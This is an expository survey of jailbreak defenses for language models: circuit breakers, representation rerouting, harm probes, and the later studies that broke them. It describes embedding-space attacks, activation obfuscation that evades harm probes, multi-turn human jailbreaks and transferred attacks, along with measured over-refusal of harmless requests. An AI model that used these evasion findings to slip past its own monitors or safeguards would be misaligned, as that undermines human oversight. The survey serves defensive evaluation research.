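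Zou and colleagues also describe Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its average was 0.8%, and it scored slightly higher than the original model on MT-Bench. Because of the other methods, these results don't show how much rerouting contributed.

The inventors reported these results themselves. They used attack examples from HarmBench to help choose their training settings, though not from the portion they used for the final test. They limited their claims to single-turn exchanges. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a later re-test in which 54.2% of automated attacks spread over several turns succeeded against the rerouted Llama 3.

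### Images, tools and new kinds of harm

Representation rerouting also reduced harmful compliance in a model that accepts images, built on Mistral-7B. The test paired 133 harmful requests with images, which an attacker with full access to the model altered to make it comply. Rerouting cut compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests did not help against this attack (compliance was 96.2%), although it had helped considerably when the images were unaltered. On two tests of ordinary image understanding, rerouting changed the scores by half a point or less.

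Representation rerouting also reduced Llama 3's compliance with harmful requests when the model acted as an agent by calling software functions, such as one that sends email. On a set of 100 harmful requests, the compliance rate fell from 58% to 8%. When the tester forced the model to begin its reply with a function call, the rate fell from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

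The researchers trained the image and agent models on new harmful examples, with images for the image model and function calls for the agent model, rather than relying on text examples alone. The results therefore show that the method works in other settings if the developer supplies suitable examples.

Another experiment measured how far protection spreads without such examples. Zou and colleagues split the harmful text into six categories, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on each, and tested every copy on all six. Each copy did well on its own category, and its robustness on the others depended largely on how similar they were to the one it had trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Protection transferred better between categories in Mistral than in Llama 3.

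This weakens the idea that training finds one general harm representation and switches it off. On Llama 3, the adapter seems to have learned something closer to a list of harmful subjects, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that different categories of risk have different harm directions. So developers need to know which topics to cover, even if they don't need to know the attack. A developer worried about biological weapons has to include text close to that subject in the circuit breaker set, because examples of fraud may not protect against it.

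### Rerouting compared with a probe

Zou and colleagues compared rerouting directly with probes. They trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, with two hidden layers, on the same harmful and retained text. Each probe scored every token of the answer, and the system replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as one token's score crossed the threshold. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many WildChat requests as the rerouted model did. For Llama 3, all three defenses refused 6.2% of these requests.

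| Setting, Llama 3 8B | No added defense | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ready-made automated jailbreaks | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Attack using the model's gradients | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
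| Average | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did best in every setting on Llama 3. The results were closer on Mistral, where rerouting averaged 11.2% and the nonlinear probe 14.3% (lower is better). The probe did better in two of the five Mistral settings, including the embedding-space attack (13.0% against 15.7% for rerouting).

The probes had an unmeasured advantage because, as the paper notes, the attackers didn't know about them or optimize against them. A gradient attack on a rerouted model automatically optimizes against the defense, because the defense is part of the weights. To optimize against a probe, the attacker has to deliberately add its score to the attack's objective. The probes would probably have done worse against an attacker who did this.

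However, these probes were weak by later standards. Each read a single layer, which on Llama 3 was the last one, and acted on single tokens without smoothing. We can't tell from the 2024 comparison whether rerouting would still beat the all-layer probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later built for Claude.

The comparison also used a refusal rate that suited rerouting, 6.2%. A developer who finds this too high can raise a probe's threshold, but changing the rerouted model's balance between robustness and refusals requires retraining the adapter with different data or weights.

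### Whether a probe still works on a rerouted model

Zou and colleagues suggest using both defenses together. That raises a practical difficulty, since rerouting deliberately moves the activations that a probe would read.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) scores the original activation (3, 4) at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. After rerouting turns the activation to (4, −3), the score is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A probe trained before rerouting could therefore fail to detect harm where rerouting has worked. A new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) would score the rerouted activation at 5, so the information may remain, but the developer has to retrain the probe to detect it.

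Even fine-tuning for a purpose other than rerouting can make an existing probe's threshold inaccurate. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes models that an attacker had fine-tuned on a few examples to weaken their refusals. A harm probe from before the attack still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995 in 72 tests. But with its old threshold, it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of those tests. Rerouting moves activations on harmful text much more deliberately, so a probe's old threshold is unlikely to work afterwards.

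A retrained probe seems to do well on clear cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues used Zou and colleagues' own data to train nonlinear probes to tell tokens in harmful answers from tokens in ordinary ones. The probes were 99.7% accurate on the original Llama 3 and 99.9% accurate on the rerouted version, where the two groups of activations were also visibly further apart. We would expect this, because the rerouting training had pushed the groups apart on the same data.

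The accuracy figures are weak evidence beyond that. Bullwinkel and colleagues split the data at random by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both training and testing, and they read different layers in the two models. High accuracy is also easy to get when the groups differ in topic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that a probe for telling food from technology reached 100%, which doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for detecting food.

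A misuse detector could still work on an unlearned model, even though Li and colleagues' probes on such models did only slightly better than guessing. Those probes had to pick the correct answer to a hazardous question, which requires the knowledge itself, whereas a detector only has to tell that the text is hazardous. RMU could make this easier, because it moves the model's activations on all hazardous text towards one known target, a pattern that is very easy to recognize.

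Zou and colleagues fed Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations were almost the same at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 onward. With circuit breakers, the activation vectors also often became much longer, although the training did not target their length. In one test on Mistral with a disguised key word, the output broke down only after the model had begun writing.

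Zou and colleagues propose that a probe could detect the breakdown, stop the output and tell the user that the system has classified the request as harmful. This would spare users the nonsense and give the developer a record of the attempt. Checking the model's internal representations for unusual length would take very little computation, while measuring their change in direction would require running the original model as well.

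A model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text less clearly when harmless questions touch on sensitive subjects. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained circuit breakers on multi-turn attacks and plotted the activations. Those for some harmless questions, such as ones about what a drug does to the body, were mixed in with those for harmful text. Refusals of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-looking requests rose accordingly, from 8% to 36% for Llama 3. A probe that reads the same activations would also have trouble separating these cases unless the developer trains the model to keep them apart, as Lu and colleagues went on to do.

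A probe may also miss the harmful outputs that rerouting misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in which someone had led the rerouted model to a harmful answer over several turns. Their probes classified most of the final answer's tokens as harmless when given the full conversation, on both the original and the rerouted model. Both defenses depend on activations that look harmful, so the same conversation could get past both.

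## What re-tests with stronger attackers found, and what they show

Zou and colleagues called rerouting "attack-agnostic" because, they argued, the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. The low attack success rates in their tests seemed to confirm this. A month later, a re-test of the same rerouted models raised one of those rates from 9.6% to 100%. The two tests measured different things, and most of the disagreement about these defenses comes from such differences in what tests measure.

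### What a robustness claim must state

Anyone who claims that a defense is robust should state what access the attacker had, whether the attacker adapted the attack to the defense, how many attempts counted, and who judged success.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds a level of access between the black-box and white-box attackers described earlier. An attacker without the weights may receive the model's probability for each possible output. These scores help a great deal because they show whether a failed attempt came close.

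A static test replays a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues complain that most tests of language-model defenses are static, or use general-purpose automated attacks on a small computing budget. Against one prompt-injection defense, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time when Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack to the defense. A high success rate on a static test does show that a defense is weak, but a low one is little evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

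Attempts matter because small chances add up. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A defense that lets through one attempt in ten therefore stops few people who are willing to try 20 times. Keeping their chance of success at 10% would require a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

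The judge is usually another language model, which can make mistakes or be misled by the same tricks as the model it is judging. This matters especially for rerouting, because a rerouted model may begin a harmful answer and then produce nonsense. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would count that as a successful attack.

### The embedding-space re-test

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the embedding-space attack on the two rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*). They kept the original evaluation code and judge but made a few simple improvements to the attack.

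| Test | Rerouted Mistral-7B | Rerouted Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved attack, one answer per request | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved attack, 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fair comparison with the original figures. The last row also counts success more generously, since an attack succeeds if any one of 20 answers is judged harmful. By the formula above, 20 independent tries at the original 9.6% would already give about 87%. The re-test exceeded that, with every request eventually producing an answer that the judge called harmful.

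The judge doesn't seem to have inflated the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random answers for each model and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success, though other answers to the same request did succeed. They also found three successes among 20 answers that the judge had counted as failures.

Schwinn and Geisler doubted the original figures before running any tests. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker with unlimited freedom over a model's numerical input should succeed every time. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel of an image by any amount can substitute a different picture. Similarly, an attacker who can set a language model's input vectors to any values should find some that lead to the harmful answer, provided the model can still produce it. A low success rate then suggests a weak search. Schwinn and Geisler admit that this rule might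 not apply directly to language models.

The provision about what the model can still produce matters because Zou and colleagues claimed to have removed its ability to produce harmful output. If they had, even a perfect search would have failed. Their 9.6% result was consistent with either a real loss of ability or a weak attack, and the re-test showed that the model still had the ability.

The improved attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models without rerouting, so the weakness is not specific to rerouting. But the test provides no evidence that rerouting protects against this attacker. Because the attack reached 100% on every model, the results don't show whether the rerouted ones took more effort to break.

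Schwinn and Geisler concede that embedding-space access is unrealistic for hosted models, whose users can send only text. Zou and colleagues had made much the same point when reporting their own results. For hosted models, the attack is useful mainly for checking how thoroughly researchers have tested a defense.

### Probes, a dozen defenses, and human attackers

In December 2024, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues reported in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers who shaped a model's activations to evade a harm probe could often cut the share of harmful cases the probe caught from 100% to 0%, while 90% of their jailbreaks still worked. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-evaluated 12 published defenses. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and past circuit breakers 100%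 of the time. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack through a chat window over several turns. These people succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, for which Zou and colleagues had reported 0% attack success in nine of ten settings.

The human test is the most relevant to hosted models because the testers could see only text. Up to three testers worked independently on each request, each for at most 30 minutes. The average successful attempt took 16.5 minutes on Cygnet and 13.9 minutes on the plain rerouted Llama 3. An answer counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and a language-model judge all accepted it, so false successes are unlikely to explain the result.

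The human testers also broke Cygnet more often than the plain rerouted model, although automated attacks had succeeded less often against Cygnet. A developer relying on the automated scores would therefore have chosen the model that people found easier to break. The human and automated success rates aren't directly comparable, because only the human testers could attack over several turns.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on the rerouted Llama 3, only slightly below the rate for the ordinary model. The language-model judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match their definition of success, so they redid by hand the five attacks they studied closely.

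Nasr and colleagues' result on circuit breakers is more convincing than their explanation for it. They group the method with defenses that train on known attacks and argue that such training doesn't generalize. But the method trains on harmful requests and answers without any attacks, which was its main claimed advantage. A better explanation has to account for why harmful answers can get past a defense that targets the answers themselves.

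### What becomes of the premise

The argument for both defenses assumed that a model can't write a harmful answer without forming a recognizable representation of harm. According to Bailey and colleagues, whether this is true depends on how many activation patterns can lead to harmful output. If only one direction in the activations can, an attacker can't get the output and also evade a probe that reads that direction. If many patterns can, a probe may detect only some of them.

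Their results suggest that many different activation patterns can evade a probe. They let a defender retrain the probe on each new set of evasive activations, and after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find others. They could also control the probe's readings precisely enough to form a QR code linking to the paper's website when the readings were plotted by layer and token. They also linked successful attacks on rerouted models to activations that looked harmless. That would explain why both defenses failed, since rerouting, like a probe, has to tell harmful activations from harmless ones.

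Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar in attacks that weren't designed to evade a probe. They kept the words of a harmful answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answer's activations generally resembled those of other harmful examples when it followed a direct request, but mostly resembled those of ordinary text when it followed the full conversation that had produced it. In four of the five conversations, the share of tokens that the probe classified as harmful dropped sharply as soon as the researchers included one earlier exchange. So the representation of a harmful answer depends on how the attacker obtained it, contrary to the reasoning behind the term "attack-agnostic".

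These results don't prove that the information was missing from the activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges, and more varied training might have enabled them to classify the longer conversations correctly. Such training does improve rerouting. When Lu and colleagues added multi-turn examples to the circuit breaker training set, the success rate of one multi-turn attack on Llama 3 fell from 58.5% to 16.5%. The results of the 70 rounds of retraining are harder to explain by a gap in the training data, although the attacker in that test could measure the probe's response and adjust to it.

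The premise does much better against attackers who ignore the probe. Bailey and colleagues also tested their probes on several well-known jailbreaks that were not in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the better probes caught over 90% of typical attacks. A harm representation thus seems to be a common by-product of harmful output but not a requirement for it. A probe based on that representation can work until attackers have both a reason and the means to suppress it.

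### Whether evasion ruins the answer

Defenders can reply that an attacker who suppresses the harm representation may also damage the answer. Bailey and colleagues found some support for this in a harmless task, writing SQL database queries. When the attack hid the SQL from a probe trained to detect it, the model still wrote queries, but they were wrong more often. The researchers also failed to find activations that preserved the model's behavior while being almost perpendicular to the natural ones, so there are limits to how far an attacker can reshape activations without changing the behavior.

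Their harmful answers showed no comparable collapse, but they faced an easier test. The researchers ran the queries against a database and checked the results, whereas the harmful answers only had to satisfy an automatic judge. A loss of accuracy that ruins a query might still leave a harmful answer looking good to the judge, even if someone who followed it would fail.

Rerouting may damage answers too. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that one strong attack on circuit breakers had a high success rate according to the standard judge, but many of the answers began to stutter partway through and were mostly unusable. Unusable answers can't explain all the results, because Schwinn and Geisler found only one false success in their sample and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

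The reply is most plausible for technical subjects, where small errors matter. In a separate experiment by Li, Han and colleagues, testers tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model that had been through RMU, the unlearning method that rerouting developed from. They found this harder than the general requests, even with a combined 240 hours to work on it. But they had no technical training in the subject, which may explain their difficulty as much as the defense does. They still beat six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points.

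### Hosted models and layers of detection

Probes are considerably harder to evade when the model is hosted and attackers have limited access to it. Besides embedding-space attacks, Bailey and colleagues tried evading probes with ordinary text. They needed the model's output probabilities and the probe's score, which a company has no reason to reveal, and they had to tailor the text to each request. These attacks worked less well than the embedding-space ones, and the team found no single text that worked across requests. This is the study's most encouraging result for probes, since universal jailbreaks worry developers most, but it shows only that one team's search failed.

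Nasr and colleagues' 100% also needs qualifying, because they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. A defense that eventually fails may still force an attacker to send so many queries that the company notices.

But some attacks that require weights can still work on a model whose weights are hidden, because an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model and send the finished text to the hosted one. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured such transfers between open models and found that 36% worked on an undefended version of Mistral.

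Adding detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks designed to fool one detector often fooled others. Attacks designed to fool either a probe that reads the answer or a detector of unusual activations also fooled probes that read the prompt.

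Nasr and colleagues got past three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They conclude that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, though it blocks unsophisticated attackers. The detectors looked for prompt injection in text, most were small models, and the attacker received their confidence scores. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to a hosted system that combines a probe with a large classifier and returns only a refusal.

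### Why open weights are a separate case

A model that anyone can download has none of the protection that limited access provides. An attacker can use embedding-space attacks and make as many attempts as their hardware allows, with no company able to notice the attempts, close the account or patch the defense. The 100% success rate in the re-test is a reasonable estimate of what a capable attacker could achieve against such a model.

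Such an attacker can also undo the defense instead of working around it. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a model defended by their improved version of rerouting relearned harmful content after fine-tuning on unsafe data. They report that other unlearning methods share this limitation.

### Rerouting methods proposed since

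Representation bending, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, changes what the training rewards. Rerouting stops changing a harmful activation once it is perpendicular to the original. Representation bending instead increases the distance between the two and adds a term that makes harmful activations resemble one another, so that the model tends to refuse consistently instead of producing random text:

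*L* = ½ × (movement on safe text) − α × (movement on unsafe text) − β × (similarity among unsafe activations) + γ × (change in output on safe text)

Movement here means the distance between the new and original activations. The second term has no lower limit because this distance can always grow. Simko and colleagues point out that training can therefore diverge and needs careful stopping rules. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sometimes sensitive to its settings.

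Across eight attacks, Yousefpour and colleagues report average success rates of 3.25% on their Mistral model and 3.13% on their Llama 3 model, compared with 11.70% and 7.96% for the rerouted models that Zou and colleagues released. For embedding-space attacks alone, the rates on their models were 2.5% and 3.3%. Schwinn and Geisler's warning about low rates applies here, because Yousefpour and colleagues' embedding-space attack succeeded only 21.7% of the time on the released rerouted Mistral, where Schwinn and Geisler had reached 57.2% with one answer per request. Yousefpour and colleagues' attack was probably too weak to show what their own model could withstand.

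Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

*L*(harmful) = ReLU(*d*(new, centre) − *d*(new, original) + *m*)

The centre is the average of the new harmful activations, and *m* is a margin. With *m* = 4, an activation at distance 2 from the centre and 5 from its original position has a loss of 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. If its distance from the original position grows to 6, the loss falls to zero and this term stops pushing it farther. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from the harmful centre. During training, a small added network also searches for activations that make the model comply, which gives the defense harder training examples than plain harmful text. Simko and colleagues report that embedding-space attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 5% of the time, down from 29% with earlier methods of this type.

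X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues' method, mainly reduces wrongful refusals. It adds a loss that separates the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. On Llama 3, the multi-turn attack succeeded 16.5% of the time against both X-Boundary and retrained circuit breakers. But X-Boundary reduced refusals of OR-Bench's harmless requests from 36% to 8%, the same rate as the undefended model. On Qwen2.5, it refused far fewer harmless requests than circuit breakers did but let through slightly more attacks.

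AnchorRep defends against attacks that transfer from one model to another. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a family of models, attacks transfer more often when the models represent harmful prompts in similar ways. They therefore train the protected model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model, with extra losses to preserve ordinary answers. Transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on the five models they tested. Attacks tailored to the defended models succeeded more often. On the two largest models, which have 14 billion parameters each, embedding-space attacks succeeded 40% to 88% of the time.

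Wertheizer and colleagues also tested the older methods. Circuit breakers turned 77% of Llama 3's answers to harmless OR-Bench requests into gibberish. The triplet method did the same to 33.6% of Mistral's answers and lowered its MT-Bench score by 2.36 points, although Simko and colleagues had reported no loss of standard performance. Representation bending raised wrongful refusals by 9.2 percentage points and still let some transferred attacks through. These figures come from the inventors of a competing method, and a defense can do badly just because someone other than its developers chose its settings.

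Simko and colleagues were in the same position when they reported that the triplet method outperformed earlier defenses of this type. No team without a rival method of its own appears to have run strong adaptive attacks on any of the four successors. Wertheizer and colleagues cite Schwinn and Geisler as showing that embedding-space attacks defeat every defense based on representations, but Schwinn and Geisler re-tested only the two original rerouted models. The newer methods may be stronger, but the evidence for them is the same kind that Zou and colleagues had in June 2024.

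## Long inputs, unseen jailbreaks and legitimate work on the same topics

A probe can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Users paste in whole code repositories, hold long conversations and ask about subjects that the training examples barely covered. Engineers call this difference between training data and real use a distribution shift. A probe should keep working after a shift if it has learned to recognize harm, but if it has only learned what its training examples look like, it will miss attacks, flag harmless users, or both.

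Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in January 2026 with probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes looked for cyber misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a computer system. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers ask much the same questions as people who defend systems, and both sound somewhat like ordinary programmers.

### Short requests in training, other kinds in the test

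Most of the training data was short. According to the published counts, it included 1,928 attacks that security experts selected and labelled, 1,206 ordinary harmless requests, and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers also trained on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened.

They used a separate validation set to pick the best version of each probe and to set its threshold. It contained only short attacks and ordinary harmless requests. The test set added kinds of input that were in neither of the other sets:

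- attacks and harmless requests embedded in very long stretches of code (the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens)
- attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to evade detection

The ordinary requests also changed, from topics unrelated to programming in the validation set to only programming in the test set.

The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version that did best in validation. This lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. The choice of design made more than 13 times as much difference.

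### Three ways to find a short attack in a long input

A mean probe dilutes a short harmful passage, as in the earlier example of 20 tokens in 2,000, and does so far more in an input of 900,000 tokens. The study tried three designs that combine the tokens differently. Each first uses a small neural network to turn the activation at token *j* into a shorter vector *y*(*j*).

The attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has a vector *v* that scores each token for harm and a vector *q* that sets the token's weight:

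*f*(attention) = [sum over *j* of exp(*q*·*y*(*j*)) × (*v*·*y*(*j*))] / [sum over *j* of exp(*q*·*y*(*j*))]

The probe has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results.

Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +4, all others score −4, and each harmful token gets e^8 (about 2,981) times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 2,000-token input, the harmful tokens have 97% of the total weight, and the weighted average score is 3.74. In a 900,000-token input, they have 6% of the weight, and the average is −3.50. Training on short inputs doesn't require the probe to learn a more extreme ratio, because this one already works on them.

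The MultiMax probe removes the dilution by taking the single highest-scoring token for each head *h*:

*f*(MultiMax) = sum over *h* of [max over *j* of *v*(*h*)·*y*(*j*)]

In the example, one head gives +4 at any input length. But acting on single tokens can cause isolated false alarms, which become more likely as the input gets longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token input has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token input has a 59% chance.

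The rolling-window attention probe is a compromise. It applies the attention formula only within a window of *w* = 10 tokens:

*v̄*(*t*) = [sum of *a*(*j*) × *v*·*y*(*j*)] / [sum of *a*(*j*)], over the ten tokens ending at *t*

where *a*(*j*) = exp(*q*·*y*(*j*)). The final score is the highest *v̄*(*t*) anywhere in the input. As with the sliding window described earlier, the rest of the input can't dilute a harmful passage, and a stray high score has to outweigh its neighbours. With equal weights, one token at +12 among nine at −4 gives −2.4, where MultiMax would give +12. The protection is only partial, because the stray token can still dominate if the probe also gives it a much larger weight than the others.

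Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments. A variant that used the MultiMax rule at test time had a slightly lower error, but its results were much less certain.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks each detector missed, and the last two give the share of harmless inputs it flagged. Flash is used here as an external classifier, prompted to judge each input.

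| Detector | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 7.76% | 3.28% |
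| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The mean linear probe performed very badly on long inputs. The attention probe did nearly as badly there, although it handled known jailbreaks well. The paper's text describes the attention probe's weakness on long inputs as too many false alarms, but these results show the opposite. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but raised more false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the harmless long inputs. The rolling-window probe kept both errors low, so it seems that probe design can solve the problem of length.

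The rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of rewritten attacks, hardly fewer than the plain attention probe, while prompted Flash missed 20.65%. The rolling-window probe also missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 13.51% for Flash. Its better way of combining token scores can't help if the scores don't reflect the harm.

The linear probe that takes the highest moving average missed very few attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The percentages in that column are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, in which case 75.41% would be 46 of them, so small differences in the column mean little.

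Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each rewritten attack in a single try without seeing how the probe responded, so the attacks weren't adaptive in the sense used in this field. The researchers had also tried giving the attacking model feedback over ten turns, but it did no better than it would have with ten fresh first tries. This attacker probably used the feedback poorly, since the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past most defenses. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

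### What the weighting of errors hides

To rank the detectors and set their thresholds, the study combined the separate error rates into one number:

overall error = (sum of *w*(*i*) × error(*i*)) / (sum of *w*(*i*))

The weight *w* is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Almost all real traffic is ordinary, so false alarms there affect the most users. The low weight on security questions is a policy choice to treat wrongly flagging a security professional as a minor problem.

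The validation set contained no harmless security questions, so this kind of error did not influence the thresholds. That may partly explain why one probe flagged three quarters of the security conversations. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming requests, seven times the rate Anthropic's team aimed for on WildChat, though the two sets of traffic are too different for a close comparison.

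The overall errors in the study's main table match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. Recalculating with 5 raises the selected probe's error from 2.64% to about 4.2% and prompted Flash's from 2.04% to about 3.1%. It also reverses the order of the two linear probes. The mean probe has the lower error in the printed figures (6.18% against 8.63%) but the higher error with the stated weights (about 12.3% against 8.5%). Flash has the lowest error either way, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that one of the rolling-window variants outperforms all the language models.

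An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The probe selected with that weight raised fewer false alarms but missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks, so the researchers changed the weight. A single error figure for a probe means little without the weights and threshold used to produce it.

### Probes that learn the look of harmful data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one public set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two sets, but caught between 0% and 43.4% of harmful requests from two other collections.

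Catching nothing is much worse than guessing, so some of these probes must have learned a misleading pattern, plausibly one based on sentence form. If the harmful training examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe can separate them by form and will then classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

Three further experiments support the criticism. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original sets, so high accuracy there doesn't require understanding harm. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the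 harmless requests in XSTest, a public set of requests that only sound dangerous.

When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly to classify requests, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on two harmful and two harmless collections. So the information was in the models, but the probes had learned to use an easier signal.

These probes were weak, though, because each was trained on at most 500 examples from each of two collections, and nothing in the training data penalized it for relying on sentence form. The study is good evidence that accuracy on familiar data proves very little, but weaker evidence about what a probe can learn from better data.

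### A dangerous topic or a harmful request

Even a probe that ignores sentence form may detect only that a conversation is about something dangerous. Someone who analyses malware after a break-in uses the same vocabulary as someone who wants to deploy it. To block misuse without blocking the analyst, a detector has to respond to what the user wants done.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz tested this with pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and he reviewed and labelled them all. He fitted a simple probe to each of five open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from public collections, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a separate harmful sample. The probes' AUROC on broad test data was between 0.996 and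 0.999. He then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to his main set of 70 pairs.

| Protected model | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Matched harmless requests blocked, of 70 | XSTest requests blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

On Llama, the probe caught every harmful request and blocked all but one of the harmless ones. A developer who had checked it only on XSTest would have seen no false alarms.

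The probes could still partly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 of the 70 pairs. But, as in the earlier example, no single threshold suited every topic. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%.

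He also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations, including small neural networks. These blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

Classifiers that used only words or short strings of characters did even worse on the pairs. Their AUROC fell from about 0.98 on the broad data to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, while the activation probes reached 0.70 to 0.86. So the activations contained some information beyond vocabulary, though too little for a usable alarm.

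The study's pairs are synthetic, and no second person labelled them. The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were versions that other people had modified to refuse less. Schwarz had submitted the paper, but it hadn't yet appeared in a journal or conference. He also used a much simpler probe than Google's and far less training data, so his result of 69 out of 70 doesn't estimate how well a commercial system would perform. The rolling-window Gemini probe, trained on hard negatives, flagged 6.71% of short harmless security questions.

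### Whether broader training data helps

These probes may have failed because their training was too narrow, and some of the results support this explanation. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs and tested them on pairs they hadn't seen, the average of the two error rates fell to between 3.6% and 11.4%. But a word-counting classifier trained the same way also did well, with an AUROC of 0.955, so the correct labels can be partly predicted from the wording of the pairs.

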